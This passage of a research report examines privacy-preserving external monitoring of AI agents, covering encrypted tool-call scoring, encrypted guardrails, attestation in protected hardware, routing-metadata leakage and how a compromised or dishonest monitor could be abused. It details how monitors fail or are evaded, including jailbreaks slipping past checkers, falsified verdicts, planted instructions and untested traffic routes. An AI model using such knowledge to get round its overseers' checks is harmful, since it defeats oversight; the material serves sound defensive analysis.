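In a toy version, suppose the operator describes a proposed tool call with two numbers, 3 and 4, and a known unsafe call has the numbers 4 and 3. A simple similarity score multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds the products, which gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Either call compared with itself would score 25, so the two calls are 96% similar.

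The secret key is 101. To encrypt a number, the operator adds a random multiple of 101:

| Number | Encrypted |
|---|---|
| 3 (proposed call) | 3 + 7 × 101 = 710 |
| 4 (proposed call) | 4 + 5 × 101 = 509 |
| 4 (unsafe call) | 4 + 2 × 101 = 206 |
| 3 (unsafe call) | 3 + 9 × 101 = 912 |

The monitor receives only the encrypted numbers and computes 710 × 206 + 509 × 912 = 610,468. The operator divides this by 101 and keeps the remainder, 24.

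This code is easy to break. Anyone who knew that 710 and 509 stood for 3 and 4 could subtract those values, get 707 and 505, and see that both are multiples of 101. Real schemes also add a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow with every multiplication, so a long calculation needs a slow step called bootstrapping to reduce them. The CKKS scheme treats the errors as rounding errors and gives approximate results, which are good enough for a similarity score.

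Checking whether an encrypted score exceeds a threshold is harder, because comparison is neither addition nor multiplication. The key holder can decrypt the score and compare it, or the server can approximate the comparison with a long series of additions and multiplications.

### SealCall, step by step

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents SealCall, which lets an outside service score tool calls that it cannot read. A program called the controller sits between the agent and its tools. The controller holds the secret key and is the enforcement point, so the operator has to trust it.

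1. When the agent proposes a tool call, the controller saves an exact copy and collects the user's task and the earlier calls and results.
2. It shortens the history by searching earlier results for values that appear in the call, such as the recipient's address. It keeps the text around a few of the matches and labels each passage with its source. In the tests, this left about a fifth of the text.
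3. A small language model turns the text into numbers that represent its meaning. The controller adds facts about the call, such as the tool's name and whether each value came from the task, the history, both or neither. A trained formula reduces all this to 128 or 256 numbers.
4. The controller encrypts these numbers and sends them to the service.
5. The service computes their similarity to each of its encrypted examples of unsafe calls, of which there are at most 32, and returns the encrypted scores.
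6. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the call if the highest one reaches a threshold.
7. If the score is below the threshold, the controller runs the copy that it saved in the first step.

The last step binds the verdict to the call. Copilot Studio's monitors must trust Microsoft to run the same call it described. SealCall's controller instead gives each check an identifier computed from the tool's name, the call's number, a random number used once and a version number for the state of the task. It releases the saved call only if an "allow" arrives in time and matches all of these.

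If the service approves an email with "prices.xlsx" attached and the agent then swaps in "internal_costs.xlsx", the controller requires a new verdict. It also requires one if another tool call changes the state of the task while the email is waiting. Replayed, malformed and late verdicts leave the call blocked. The controller passed all 36 tests of these rules. It probably wouldn't detect a colleague overwriting "prices.xlsx" on the company's server, because it tracks the agent's own steps.

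### How well SealCall detects unsafe calls

The test set contained 1,252 proposed calls, 717 safe and 535 unsafe, from AgentDojo and AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. Luo and colleagues kept each group of related tasks entirely in either the training or the test data. They compared SealCall with logistic regression, a simple weighted sum like RouteScan's detector, and with a support vector machine, a more complex classifier.

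| Scoring method | F1 | False positives | Encrypted scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.176 s |
| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.043 s |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.267 s |

These figures imply that SealCall caught about 83% of the unsafe calls and logistic regression about 94%. False positives are a bigger problem for an agent that makes many calls. If SealCall's 11.2% false positive rate held in ordinary work and its errors were independent, about 70% (1 − 0.888¹⁰) of harmless tasks with ten tool calls would stop at least once. Choosing a stricter limit on false positives in advance did not solve this, because a threshold that flagged at most 10% of safe calls in the calibration data flagged 15.3% in the test data.

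The encryption did not cause these errors. In all 760 comparisons, which covered several scoring methods, the encrypted calculation led to the same verdict as the unencrypted one. The largest error in SealCall's final score was about 0.0000015, which can change a verdict only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold.

Logistic regression also works on encrypted data, and it was faster and more accurate than SealCall. SealCall's advantage is that the controller can see which unsafe example the call resembled, so a human reviewer can inspect that example. StepGuard, a checker that reads the unencrypted text, also did somewhat better than SealCall. On 416 of the calls, StepGuard reached an F1 of 0.882 and SealCall 0.837, although StepGuard's developers may have trained it on some of the same tasks.

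SealCall may not need an outside service. Once the controller has prepared the numbers, it could score the call itself in about 19 microseconds without encryption. It would need the unsafe examples, but the current design does not hide them from the controller. A query with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else returns the first number of every example, so with 256-number queries the controller could recover all the examples in 256 requests. The provider could therefore give the operator the examples and lose little secrecy. Luo and colleagues accept this leak because they trust the controller. For providers that want to protect their examples, they suggest a different protocol that reveals only the final result. That protocol would strengthen the case for an outside service, but they have not built it.

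### SealCall and the one-second limit

In the speed test, with 256 numbers and 16 examples, turning the text into numbers took 0.485 seconds on average, and encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds. The whole check averaged 0.663 seconds, with a 95th percentile of 1.158 seconds. At least one check in 20 would therefore have missed a one-second limit like Copilot Studio's, even with no network delay. A 200-millisecond round trip would raise the average to 0.86 seconds.

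The test used one thread of a laptop processor. A server would probably be faster, especially at turning text into numbers, which was done unencrypted and would suit a graphics processor. But no other customers were competing for the service during the test. Each check sent 0.33 megabytes and received 0.13. The 256 numbers in the query would take up about one kilobyte unencrypted, so encryption made the query roughly 300 times larger.

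### What the tool's name gave away

Luo and colleagues also tested how much of the input a detector needs. Using logistic regression and the threshold meant to limit false positives to 10%, they got an F1 of 0.879 from the text and the facts about the call, and 0.846 from the tool's name alone. Even the name-only detector scored higher than SealCall, which got 0.812 under the same threshold rule.

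This seems to contradict Zavrak, whose metadata detector reached an AUROC of only 0.640 on unseen tasks. Differences between the attacks probably explain most of the gap, since Zavrak's attacks mostly left the choice of tools unchanged. In the SealCall data, the type of tool was a strong clue to whether a call was unsafe. About 74% of calls to publishing tools and 69% of calls to sending tools were unsafe, compared with only 14% of calls outside the four named types.

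The two tests also differed in design, since Zavrak judged whole sessions while Luo and colleagues judged single calls. Both kept training and test tasks separate, but AgentDojo combines the same attackers' goals with many user tasks, so a detector could have seen the same forbidden call in training and again in testing. The scores are also on different scales, and even a detector that flags every call in the SealCall data gets an F1 of 0.60. Neither study shows whether tool names are good or bad evidence in general. An operator could test a list of tool names on its own traffic before paying for anything more elaborate.

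The permitted email to Dana and the forbidden one cannot be told apart by the tool's name, because only the context differs. Luo and colleagues built 80 groups of four cases to test whether SealCall can make such distinctions. The proposed call and the history were the same throughout a group, but the call was authorised in two cases and not in the other two, because of a change in the recipient, the purpose, the authority of a source or an earlier condition. SealCall never classified all four cases in a group correctly, while coin flips would get about five groups right on average. SealCall did worse because it tended to give the same verdict whether or not the call was authorised.

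Logistic regression also failed on every group, so the choice of scorer was not the cause. The cases were artificial and followed only two templates, and a simple program written to read those templates solved them all. Still, the text that the controller received contained the necessary information, which did not affect the verdict. When the researchers reworded 100 tasks without changing their meaning, SealCall's F1 hardly changed. SealCall's numbers seem to capture a task's subject much better than its conditions.

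### HE-Guardrail and the verdict nobody sees

SealCall's controller decrypts the score, so the operator knows which calls it blocked. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a service where the language model itself runs on encrypted prompts. The user holds the key, so the company running the model cannot read the prompt or the reply. A user could therefore ask for something harmful without the company knowing. HE-Guardrail blocks harmful replies without revealing to the company that it has done so.

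The server computes an encrypted verdict *g*, which is close to 1 for a safe prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one. If *Y* is the model's reply and *R* a standard refusal, both encoded as numbers, the server returns

*Z* = *gY* + (1 − *g*)*R* + noise

The user gets the reply if *g* is 1 and the refusal if it is 0. The server performs the same calculation in both cases, so the company can't tell which one it sent.

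HE-Guardrail adds noise because *g* is only approximately 0 or 1. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, the model's reply is the first and the refusal is the fourth. If *g* is 0.01, the user decrypts (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99). The largest number corresponds to the refusal, but the 0.01 reveals the word that the server meant to suppress. The noise hides the 0.01 under larger random numbers, which shrink almost to zero when the prompt is safe.

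The researchers ran Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on encrypted prompts with three checkers. Llama Guard reads the prompt, JBShield examines the model's internal activity, and GradSafe calculates how training the model to comply with the prompt would change its parameters. The table gives averages over six types of jailbreak (2,215 prompts or conversations in total) and the share of 1,805 harmless prompts that each checker refused.

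| Checker | Attacks it let through | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.7% | 7.1% | 1.83% |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 0.06% |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 0.17% |

Llama Guard stopped most of the attacks but reduced the number that succeeded by only about a third, because the model would have refused many of the blocked prompts anyway. JBShield stopped 23% of the attacks and prevented essentially none of the successful ones. All three checkers let through at least 98.5% of the attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. The encrypted checkers gave the same verdicts as ordinary ones in 99.7% of cases, so these weak results come from the checkers themselves rather than the encryption.

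Running Llama Guard separately took about 140 gibibytes of extra memory, which filled most of a second NVIDIA H200, one of the largest graphics processors. Packing both models' data into the same encrypted numbers can avoid this, but the system then handled eight requests at a time instead of 16. GradSafe needed about 110 extra gibibytes and JBShield about 5. None of the checkers delayed the reply, since generating 200 encrypted tokens took longer than any of the checks. Min and colleagues do not report the total reply time.

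The company that runs the model also runs these checks, so HE-Guardrail is not an external monitor. Keeping the verdicts encrypted would also cause problems for an external monitor. Nobody receives an alert, counts the attempts or suspends the account, so an attacker can keep trying new prompts until one works. A monitor that has to report incidents needs at least some of its verdicts in readable form.

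### Matching against a secret list

A monitor can recognise some material without judging its meaning, because somebody has already identified it as harmful. Online services have long searched for known images of child sexual abuse this way, by comparing a hash of each uploaded image with hashes of the known images. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023) reviews methods for doing this on services that cannot read their users' messages. These methods may have to hide the user's image from the service, and also keep the service's list of hashes secret so that offenders can't test their material against it.

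An exact hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so these systems use hashes that stay similar when the content is similar. The distance between two hashes is often the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ at two positions. A file matches if its hash is within a chosen distance *T* of any hash on the list. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) makes this comparison under homomorphic encryption, with an example threshold of 8 bits. The decrypted result is only yes or no.

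*Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) applies private matching to malicious programs sent by email, and its method could also check files that an agent sends or downloads. The sender's computer and the security company's server first run a slow joint check, in which the server does not see the file and the sender does not see the server's list of malicious programs. The two computers calculate the file's hash together, using a cryptographic technique called a garbled circuit, to prevent a dishonest sender from submitting the hash of a harmless file instead. If the file passes, the server stores a token that stands for it.

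Just before opening the file, the recipient's computer then makes a much faster check to confirm that the server still holds a valid token for exactly that content. With Half-Moon Cookie, the security company can withdraw the token if it later discovers that the file is malicious, whereas a signed certificate from the sender would not reflect that discovery. Like SealCall's saved copy, the design protects against content changing between the check and its use, but it also covers cases where the file stays the same and the list changes.

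Garbled circuits are slow and require sending a lot of data, so the researchers did most of the computation outside them. For a 194-kilobyte attachment, computing the whole hash in one circuit would have taken 231 times as long and sent more than 43,000 times as much data.

List matching would not stop the email to Dana, since the cost file is a legitimate document that no security company has listed. It also raises the question of who controls the list, and users who cannot see the list cannot easily tell when entries are added. In 2021, Apple and a group of academics separately proposed private matching for users' images. Scheffler and Mayer report that civil society groups feared governments would press for other kinds of content to be added, and Apple and the academics themselves became reluctant to go ahead.

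### Checkers inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the software that its owner controls. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how such an environment can prove which program it is running. An external monitor could use it as follows:

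1. The monitor loads its checker into the protected area. The hardware encrypts the area's memory, so the monitor's staff see only unreadable data.
2. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement. The signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed report is called an attestation.
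4. The operator verifies the signature and compares the measurement with one computed from the checker's published code.
5. If they match, the operator sends the conversation through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The checker decrypts it, reads it and returns a verdict.

The checker works on unencrypted text, so it can be a large language model that reads the whole conversation, including the reason Dana may or may not receive the cost file. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a protected-hardware system that runs Llama-3 8B on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and provides attestations for both. Llama-3 8B is a chatbot model, but Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, is about the same size. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) argues that protected hardware is the only practical way to keep data private while a language model processes it. HE-Guardrail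 has since run an 8-billion-parameter model under encryption, but its hardware needs suggest that the argument still holds for most operators. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) presents research on using protected hardware to protect Claude's users.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measures the overhead of attestation in a system that lets an agent's developer prove to users that each reply went through a published checker. The attestation includes a hash of the user's message and the reply, so the developer cannot reuse it for a different reply. The researchers changed the checker's code ten times, and the attestation and the reply 100 times each. Verification correctly failed every time.

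Running the system in AWS's protected environment added 25–38% to the time for checks and replies. A check with Llama Guard rose from 0.42 to 0.55 seconds, and producing an attestation took another 0.1 seconds. The total is about the same as SealCall's average, for a checker that reads the text itself. The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, against $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because everything has to fit in its memory. However, Llama Guard ran at an outside provider, so the text left the protected area. The results therefore cover the time and money needed to prove that a check took place, but not to keep the text secret during the check.

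### What an attestation leaves out

An attestation identifies the checker but does not show how well it works. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe items, and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. Users also need to see the checker's code to know what the attested measurement refers to, so a dishonest developer can study it too and look for harmful replies that pass.

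The measurement may not cover everything that affects the program. For example, a setting outside the measured code might make the monitor's checker save a copy of each conversation for debugging. The attestation would look the same whether or not the monitor kept copies. Gloria Z says such gaps are perhaps the most likely way for the approach to fail, and cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised them.

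An attestation also covers only one protected area. An operator could show a regulator a properly attested checker while sending some of its traffic to a second machine with no checker. To rule this out, the regulator would need to account for all the operator's machines or control the only route by which replies can leave.

The hardware also has weaknesses. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract its keys, and attackers running other programs on the same chip have sometimes inferred protected data from side effects such as timing. Anyone who obtained the chip maker's signing keys could produce valid attestations for software that never ran. Gloria Z was mainly considering treaties between states, where the party under inspection owns the machines and may have influence over the chip maker. A machine-parts manufacturer that wants to hide its prices from a monitoring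 company faces a much weaker opponent than a state.

Updates are a more routine problem. A monitor may want to change its checker every day as new attacks appear, but each change produces a new measurement. The operator can review every version before sending it any data, which is slow, or accept whatever the monitor signs, which means trusting the monitor again. Tetali's OpenAI conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

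OpenAI faces these problems with business customers whose data it has promised not to keep. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's earlier checks for these customers judged each interaction separately, although some serious risks appear only over several. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that stores the content in encrypted form under the customer's control and reviews it automatically. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content. If the customer declines, OpenAI's staff must decide how to respond to a severe alert without reading the conversation that caused it.

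### Whom each method requires one to trust

None of these methods removes the need for trust, but each shifts it to a different party.

| Method | What the checking service can see | What its users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary callout | Everything the operator sends | The monitor, with both the text and the verdict |
| SealCall | Encrypted numbers, and the time and number of checks | The operator's own controller, and the service to compute the scores honestly |
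| HE-Guardrail | Encrypted prompts, replies and verdicts | The server to run the model and the check as agreed |
| Half-Moon Cookie | Whether a file passed, but not the file | The security company to list only harmful files |
| Protected hardware | Whatever the approved code releases | The chip maker, the physical security of the machine, and whoever reviewed the code |

In SealCall, a dishonest service could return an encrypted low score for every call, and the controller would let them all through. Luo and colleagues assume that the service follows the protocol, and suggest cryptographic proofs of correct calculation as an extension. The operator can also use a test that needs less computation, mixing in calls that it knows should score high. The service cannot tell these from real calls because it can't read either. If the service falsified 5% of its scores at random, 100 such tests would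 have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of exposing it. The operator would have to spread the tests across normal traffic, since the service can still see when each request arrives.

For the email to Dana, the manufacturer needs a checker that understands the terms of the joint project. Protected hardware can run one fast enough, provided the manufacturer trusts the chip maker more than it trusts the monitor. If it trusts neither, it can download a checker and run it on its own machines, but it must then maintain the checker itself and loses what an outside monitor learns from attacks on other customers.

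## What the external monitor learns about users

To judge one email to Dana, a monitor may receive an employee's name and messages, along with Brightwater's customer record. The effect on privacy depends on what the monitor receives, what it needs for a verdict, what it retains, and what it can infer. An operator can reduce each of these separately, but reducing one may not reduce the others.

### Receiving more than the check needs

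Copilot Studio sends the monitor each proposed tool call, along with the recent chat and the outputs of earlier tools, although CrowdStrike's product analyses only the tool's name and input values. If the office agent looks up Brightwater's customer record and then plans to email Dana, the monitor receives the record as well as the proposed email.

| Question | Answer for CrowdStrike and the email to Dana |
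|---|---|
| What does the monitor receive? | The employee's request and identity, the recent chat, the customer record and the proposed email |
| What does it need? | To check the recipients, only the tool's name and the addresses |
| What does it retain? | The latest message and the chat history, unless the customer limits logging to metadata |
| What can it infer? | Who the manufacturer's customers are, what they pay and which employee deals with them |

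The customer record doesn't help CrowdStrike reach its verdict, but if the service stored the record, an intruder in CrowdStrike's systems could read it. Microsoft warns that a monitoring provider may process and store data outside the customer's region, and leaves the customer to check the provider's terms. To stop sharing data, a customer has to disconnect the monitor.

Operators may be able to avoid this, because Microsoft also lets customers build their own monitoring service. An operator could build a small one that receives the full callout, removes the chat and the customer record, and forwards only the tool's name and inputs to an outside monitor. The outside monitor would have to accept requests in that form, and the two services together would have to respond within Copilot Studio's one-second limit.

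Data minimisation, a principle of EU data-protection law, limits personal data to what its purpose requires. The amount a monitor needs depends on the rule it applies. If an AI tries to email a cost file to Dana, for example, her address is enough to check her against a list of permitted recipients. But if she may see costs only for a joint project, the monitor also needs to know whether the email belongs to that project. The operator could send the whole chat, or it could check this itself and send one extra field, "recipient may see costs: yes". The extra field reveals much less, but the monitor then relies on the operator to fill it in correctly.

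### Sensitive subjects in routing records

A privacy problem remains even if a gateway stores no text. Many gateways use a router that reads each request and sends it to a cheap or an expensive model. The gateway's records may show which model answered each user, and that choice depends on what the user wrote.

*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* tests how much these choices reveal, using 1.7 million real requests from two public chat collections. Two of the routers, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001, choose between a strong and a weak model. The researcher set both to send half of the ordinary requests to the strong model, then compared sensitive requests with ordinary ones of similar length. The table shows the percentage-point difference in the share that reached the strong model.

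| Subject | RouteLLM | notdiamond-0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −33 | −15 |
| Harassment | −19 | −17 |
| Self-harm | −19 | −3 |
| Sexual | +10 | −5 |

The harassment and self-harm figures cover only prompts absent from the exploratory analysis. Repeated prompts had inflated the gaps, which were 32 and 24 points for RouteLLM on the full data. The self-harm gap for notdiamond-0001 could be due to chance.

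One routing decision reveals little. If a share *p* of sensitive requests and a share *q* of ordinary ones reach the strong model, an observer who sees only the decision can distinguish the two kinds with an AUROC of

½ + ½|*p* − *q*|

RouteLLM sent 19.2% of medical requests to the strong model, against 50% of ordinary ones, which gives 0.65.

The researcher then tried to distinguish people who asked medical questions in at least a fifth of their requests from people who never asked them. Twenty of RouteLLM's decisions per person gave an AUROC of 0.71, below the researcher's preset target of 0.75. Message lengths alone gave 0.54. If the subject had been the only influence on routing, 20 decisions should have given about 0.83, but people's routing also differed for other reasons. A third router, which sorts requests by subject, gave 0.92. This is probably too high, because the router's labels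 helped select the messages that the researcher's labelling model read.

An AUROC of 0.71 is too low to identify individuals reliably. Suppose 60 of 1,000 employees often ask medical questions, and their employer sets a threshold that flags 10% of the others. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the employer would flag about 19 of the 60 and 94 of the other 940, so roughly five in six flags would be wrong. These guesses could still harm people, including those wrongly flagged.

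The medical results are also uncertain because a language model labelled the requests. An AI assistant checked a sample and agreed with only 70% of the medical labels, while the researcher had required 85%. This problem does not affect the harassment and self-harm results, which use labels from an automated moderation system, but nobody checked those labels for the study.

Sharing only totals would do little to limit what the monitor learns about users. The number of requests that reached the strong model, which an itemised bill might show, was enough to produce the AUROC of 0.71. In a related test, using the full sequence of decisions raised the AUROC by only about 0.02.

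In an OpenRouter organisation, every member can see the model, cost and timing of every other member's requests. Outside monitoring services may still receive the model's name, the cost and a user identifier in privacy modes that remove the text of prompts and replies. This metadata can also outlast the text. The self-hosted version of Helicone, another gateway, sets a three-month limit on stored prompts and replies but not on metadata, and LiteLLM by default never deletes its spending logs.

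### The price of hiding the pattern

The most effective defence against the per-request leak gives each subject its own threshold, so that medical and ordinary requests of similar length reach the strong model equally often. With accurate labels, this cut RouteLLM's medical gap from 33 points to almost zero. In a separate test on benchmark questions, it reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and lowered the price by 2–4%. When a cheap classifier replaced the accurate labels, a medical gap of 15 points remained.

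It is harder to stop an observer from identifying people over many requests. The table gives the AUROC after 20 requests for identifying people who frequently ask medical questions, and the share of its own estimated benefit that RouteLLM kept.

| Defence | AUROC from the total | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 100% |
| Random choice for half of the requests | 0.69 | About 50% |
| Equal rates for each subject, with accurate labels | 0.60 | 99% |
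| One fixed model for each person | 0.60 | 60% |
| Exactly half of each person's requests to each model | 0.50 | 23% |

The benefit is RouteLLM's own estimate of how much its choices improve on random ones. That estimate is doubtful because, on the benchmark questions, RouteLLM was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than random routing that sent the same share of requests to the strong model.

The last defence handles each person's requests in pairs. The router chooses a model for the first request, and the system sends the second to the other model, so after any even number of requests each model has received exactly half. This hides the total but not the sequence, so an observer with the log can ignore every second entry and read the router's real decisions from the rest. That attack reached an AUROC of 0.73, almost the same as reading the full log with no defence.

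An operator that shares metadata with an outside monitor can leave out the model's name if no rule depends on it. It should also consider leaving out the cost, since an expensive model may be recognisable from its price.

Metadata can be enough to identify the original conversation. The researcher withheld the per-request tables, which contained no text, because someone could use the token counts and router scores to match a row to a conversation in the public collections. A monitor could match its metadata in a similar way if it had another copy of the conversations.

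### Recovering text from embeddings

Some checkers, including SealCall, work on embeddings, which are numbers that represent a text's meaning. An operator might send a monitor embeddings instead of text to keep the text private, but a monitor that can run the embedding model can still test guesses about what the text says. The model normally gives the same numbers for the same text, so the monitor can embed a guess and check whether the numbers match.

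Suppose the agent tells Dana, "Your discount is 12%." A monitor that knows the standard wording can recover the number by embedding the sentence with every whole number from 1 to 100 and checking which embedding matches the one it received.

This method fails when the monitor does not know the wording, but a trained model can search for it. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues did this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their model guesses the text, embeds the guess, compares that embedding with the target, and corrects the guess over several rounds. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and many chat messages and tool inputs are about that short. It also recovered full names from clinical notes.

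Operators should protect embeddings as carefully as text, for example by encrypting them, as SealCall does. RouteScan's measurements appear to leak less information than embeddings, since the attacker in its privacy tests could not reconstruct exact details.

### Deleting prompts and reviewing them later

Deleting a prompt immediately after the verdict protects the user if someone later breaks into the monitor, but it destroys evidence. If researchers discover a new attack in March, the monitor cannot search February's conversations for it. If a user appeals a suspension, nobody may be able to check what they wrote.

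OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, replies and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features separately store data they need to complete a task.

Customers can apply for zero data retention, which excludes their content from the abuse-monitoring logs, but OpenAI must approve the request and may impose additional requirements. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them and report them as the law requires.

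Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for business customers to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, an encrypted system that the customer controls, and planned to start rolling it out in September. Anthropic's approach leaves evidence with the company that investigates abuse, while OpenAI's leaves it with the customer.

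A 30-day log helps against some campaigns. It could hold all ten days of the Moonshot campaign that Anthropic described, but an attacker who made one attempt every 31 days would never have two attempts in the log at once.

An operator could keep only the conversations that a checker flags, but it would then lose the ones the checker missed, which a better checker would need to find. It could instead keep the verdict and a hash of each conversation. The hash can confirm that a text someone produces later is the one the monitor checked, but nobody can run a new checker on a hash. The operator could also keep the text while the monitor keeps only an identifier, so that the monitor has to request any conversation it has a reason to review.

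Each company also deletes its own copy on its own schedule. If the operator deletes a conversation after seven days, the model's provider after 30 days, and the monitor only when the contract ends, a copy remains until then.

### A monitor inside the operator's network

An operator can avoid sending most of its text to the monitoring company by running the company's checker on its own machines. HiddenLayer's *Endpoints and Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run its Prompt Analyzer, which returns a true-or-false verdict and leaves any blocking to the application.

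| Mode | Where the check runs | What HiddenLayer receives | What HiddenLayer may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | On HiddenLayer's service | All the text that the operator submits | Prompts and replies, to improve its products |
| Hybrid | On the operator's machines | Detections, for display in HiddenLayer's console | Prompts and replies from detections, unless the operator turns this off |
| Disconnected | On the operator's machines | Nothing | Nothing |

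Hybrid is the default for operators who install the checker themselves. It sends HiddenLayer far less text than the hosted service does, but that text may be unusually private. One of HiddenLayer's detectors looks for personal data, so the messages it flags are the most likely to contain names or account numbers. If it flags 100 of 10,000 messages, the default settings let HiddenLayer collect those 100 and keep the other 9,900 inside the operator's network.

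HiddenLayer's *Frequently Asked Questions* names the setting that an operator must set to "false" during installation to stop the collection of prompts. The same page describes the collection more broadly, as prompts and outputs from a hybrid installation, without limiting it to detections. An operator could find out whether it is limited to detections by checking what its installation sends.

In disconnected mode, HiddenLayer is not an external monitor, just as Meta is not one when an operator runs Llama Guard on its own machines. The operator has to read the alerts itself.

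SUPERWISE's *Data privacy*, the vendor's account of its own product, describes an arrangement between the hybrid and disconnected modes. The gateway runs on the customer's side, replaces sensitive text with placeholders or blocks the request, and sends only operational metadata to SUPERWISE. If that metadata includes each user's identifier and the models they used, the routing study suggests it could still reveal private subjects.

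Keeping the checker local also does not stop other software from sending the text out. In the routing study, the researcher's rules required conversation text to stay on a single machine, but 1,060 excerpts appeared in the terminal of an AI coding assistant, which sent them to its provider, Anthropic. The researcher discovered this in a later code audit and disclosed it.

### Who is responsible under EU law

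The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns different duties to controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. If the manufacturer hires a monitor to check its office agent, the manufacturer is normally the controller and the monitor is its processor. If a software company runs the agent for the manufacturer, that company is also a processor and needs the manufacturer's authorisation to hire the monitor.

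These roles depend on what each company does, whatever the contract calls the companies. A monitor that uses customers' prompts to improve its own product is probably a controller for that use, because the purpose is its own. If so, it needs a legal basis for the use, and the manufacturer needs one for sharing the data for that purpose.

HiddenLayer's published contracts differ on how the company may use customer data. The *End User License Agreement* (2026), last updated in February, lets the company use customer data to improve its software and makes the customer responsible for having a legal basis to share it. Under the *Master Terms* (2026), updated in June, the company may use customer content mainly to provide the product, but it may also use metadata and de-identified data for its own purposes and keep them after the contract ends. The wording leaves unclear whether the metadata must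 be de-identified too.

A HiddenLayer data-protection agreement allows the company to use personal information only to perform its services and forbids it to sell the information. But if the Master Terms conflict with the data-protection agreement attached to them, the Master Terms prevail unless that agreement provides otherwise. A customer therefore needs to know which documents its order form includes and which one prevails.

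The licence agreement also bars customers from processing health, credit card and personal financial data with the software, unless the product's documentation requires it or HiddenLayer agrees in writing. An operator cannot easily guarantee compliance, since a chatbot user can mention a diagnosis at any time. The operator would need to remove such data before calling the monitor or negotiate an exception. After the contract ends, HiddenLayer has 60 days to delete customer data held on its software. The agreement does not make clear whether this covers copies the company has already used to improve its products.

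The GDPR requires a binding contract between controller and processor. The processor must:

- act only on the controller's documented instructions
- keep the data secure and confidential
- obtain authorisation before using other processors
- help the controller respond to people's requests about their data
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- allow audits

A manufacturer that connects an outside monitor to Copilot Studio needs a separate contract with the monitoring company to govern that company's handling of the data, because the manufacturer's contract with Microsoft does not cover it.

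Additional rules apply if the monitor is outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Sending personal data to the monitor counts as a transfer abroad, and so does giving its staff remote access to data stored in Europe. Unless the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately, the manufacturer usually needs a safeguard, such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, and has to check whether local law would prevent the monitor from honouring it.

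The same rules apply to metadata that relates to an identifiable person. An employer that used routing records to guess which employees ask about their health could also face the GDPR's stricter rules on health data, even if it never saw a prompt. Running the checker in disconnected mode avoids sending data to the monitoring company, but the manufacturer still has to justify its own monitoring and tell employees and customers about it.

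## How off-path monitoring can fail or be compromised

A contract can limit what a monitoring company does with the manufacturer's data, but it does not bind someone who breaks into that company. The damage depends on what the compromised component can read, whether it can change traffic, and which credentials it holds. Monitoring can also fail without an intruder if the operator never sends the monitor the relevant traffic.

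### What an intruder could do from each position

An intruder inside an inline proxy who wants the manufacturer's internal costs could wait for someone to mention them, or change a tool call so that the agent emails the intruder the file. Xie and colleagues point out that a coding agent's tools can run commands and install software on a developer's machine, so an altered call runs with the developer's permissions. The proxy also usually holds the keys to the operator's accounts with model providers, because it attaches them to each request. An intruder who copies a key can keep using it from elsewhere until someone revokes it.

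A callout service doesn't need those keys, but an intruder there could still keep whatever the operator sends and return false verdicts. Blocking every call would stop the agent and soon draw complaints. Allowing every call is harder to notice, although a monitor that normally blocks 100 calls a day should attract attention if it suddenly blocks none. If the intruder allows only their own calls, the number of blocked calls barely changes. Some operators also let the monitor rewrite text, as Grafana's customers can, so an intruder could plant instructions in a prompt.

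A third party that receives mirrored copies of traffic can leak them but can't change the original traffic. Its verdicts arrive after the traffic has passed, but if the operator acts on them automatically, a false verdict could still get an innocent customer suspended.

| Compromised component | What an intruder can read | What an intruder can change | Credentials the job requires |
|---|---|---|---|
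| Inline proxy | All the traffic it carries | Prompts, replies and tool calls | Usually the model providers' keys |
| Callout service | The fields the operator sends | Verdicts, and text if the operator accepts rewrites | None for the model |
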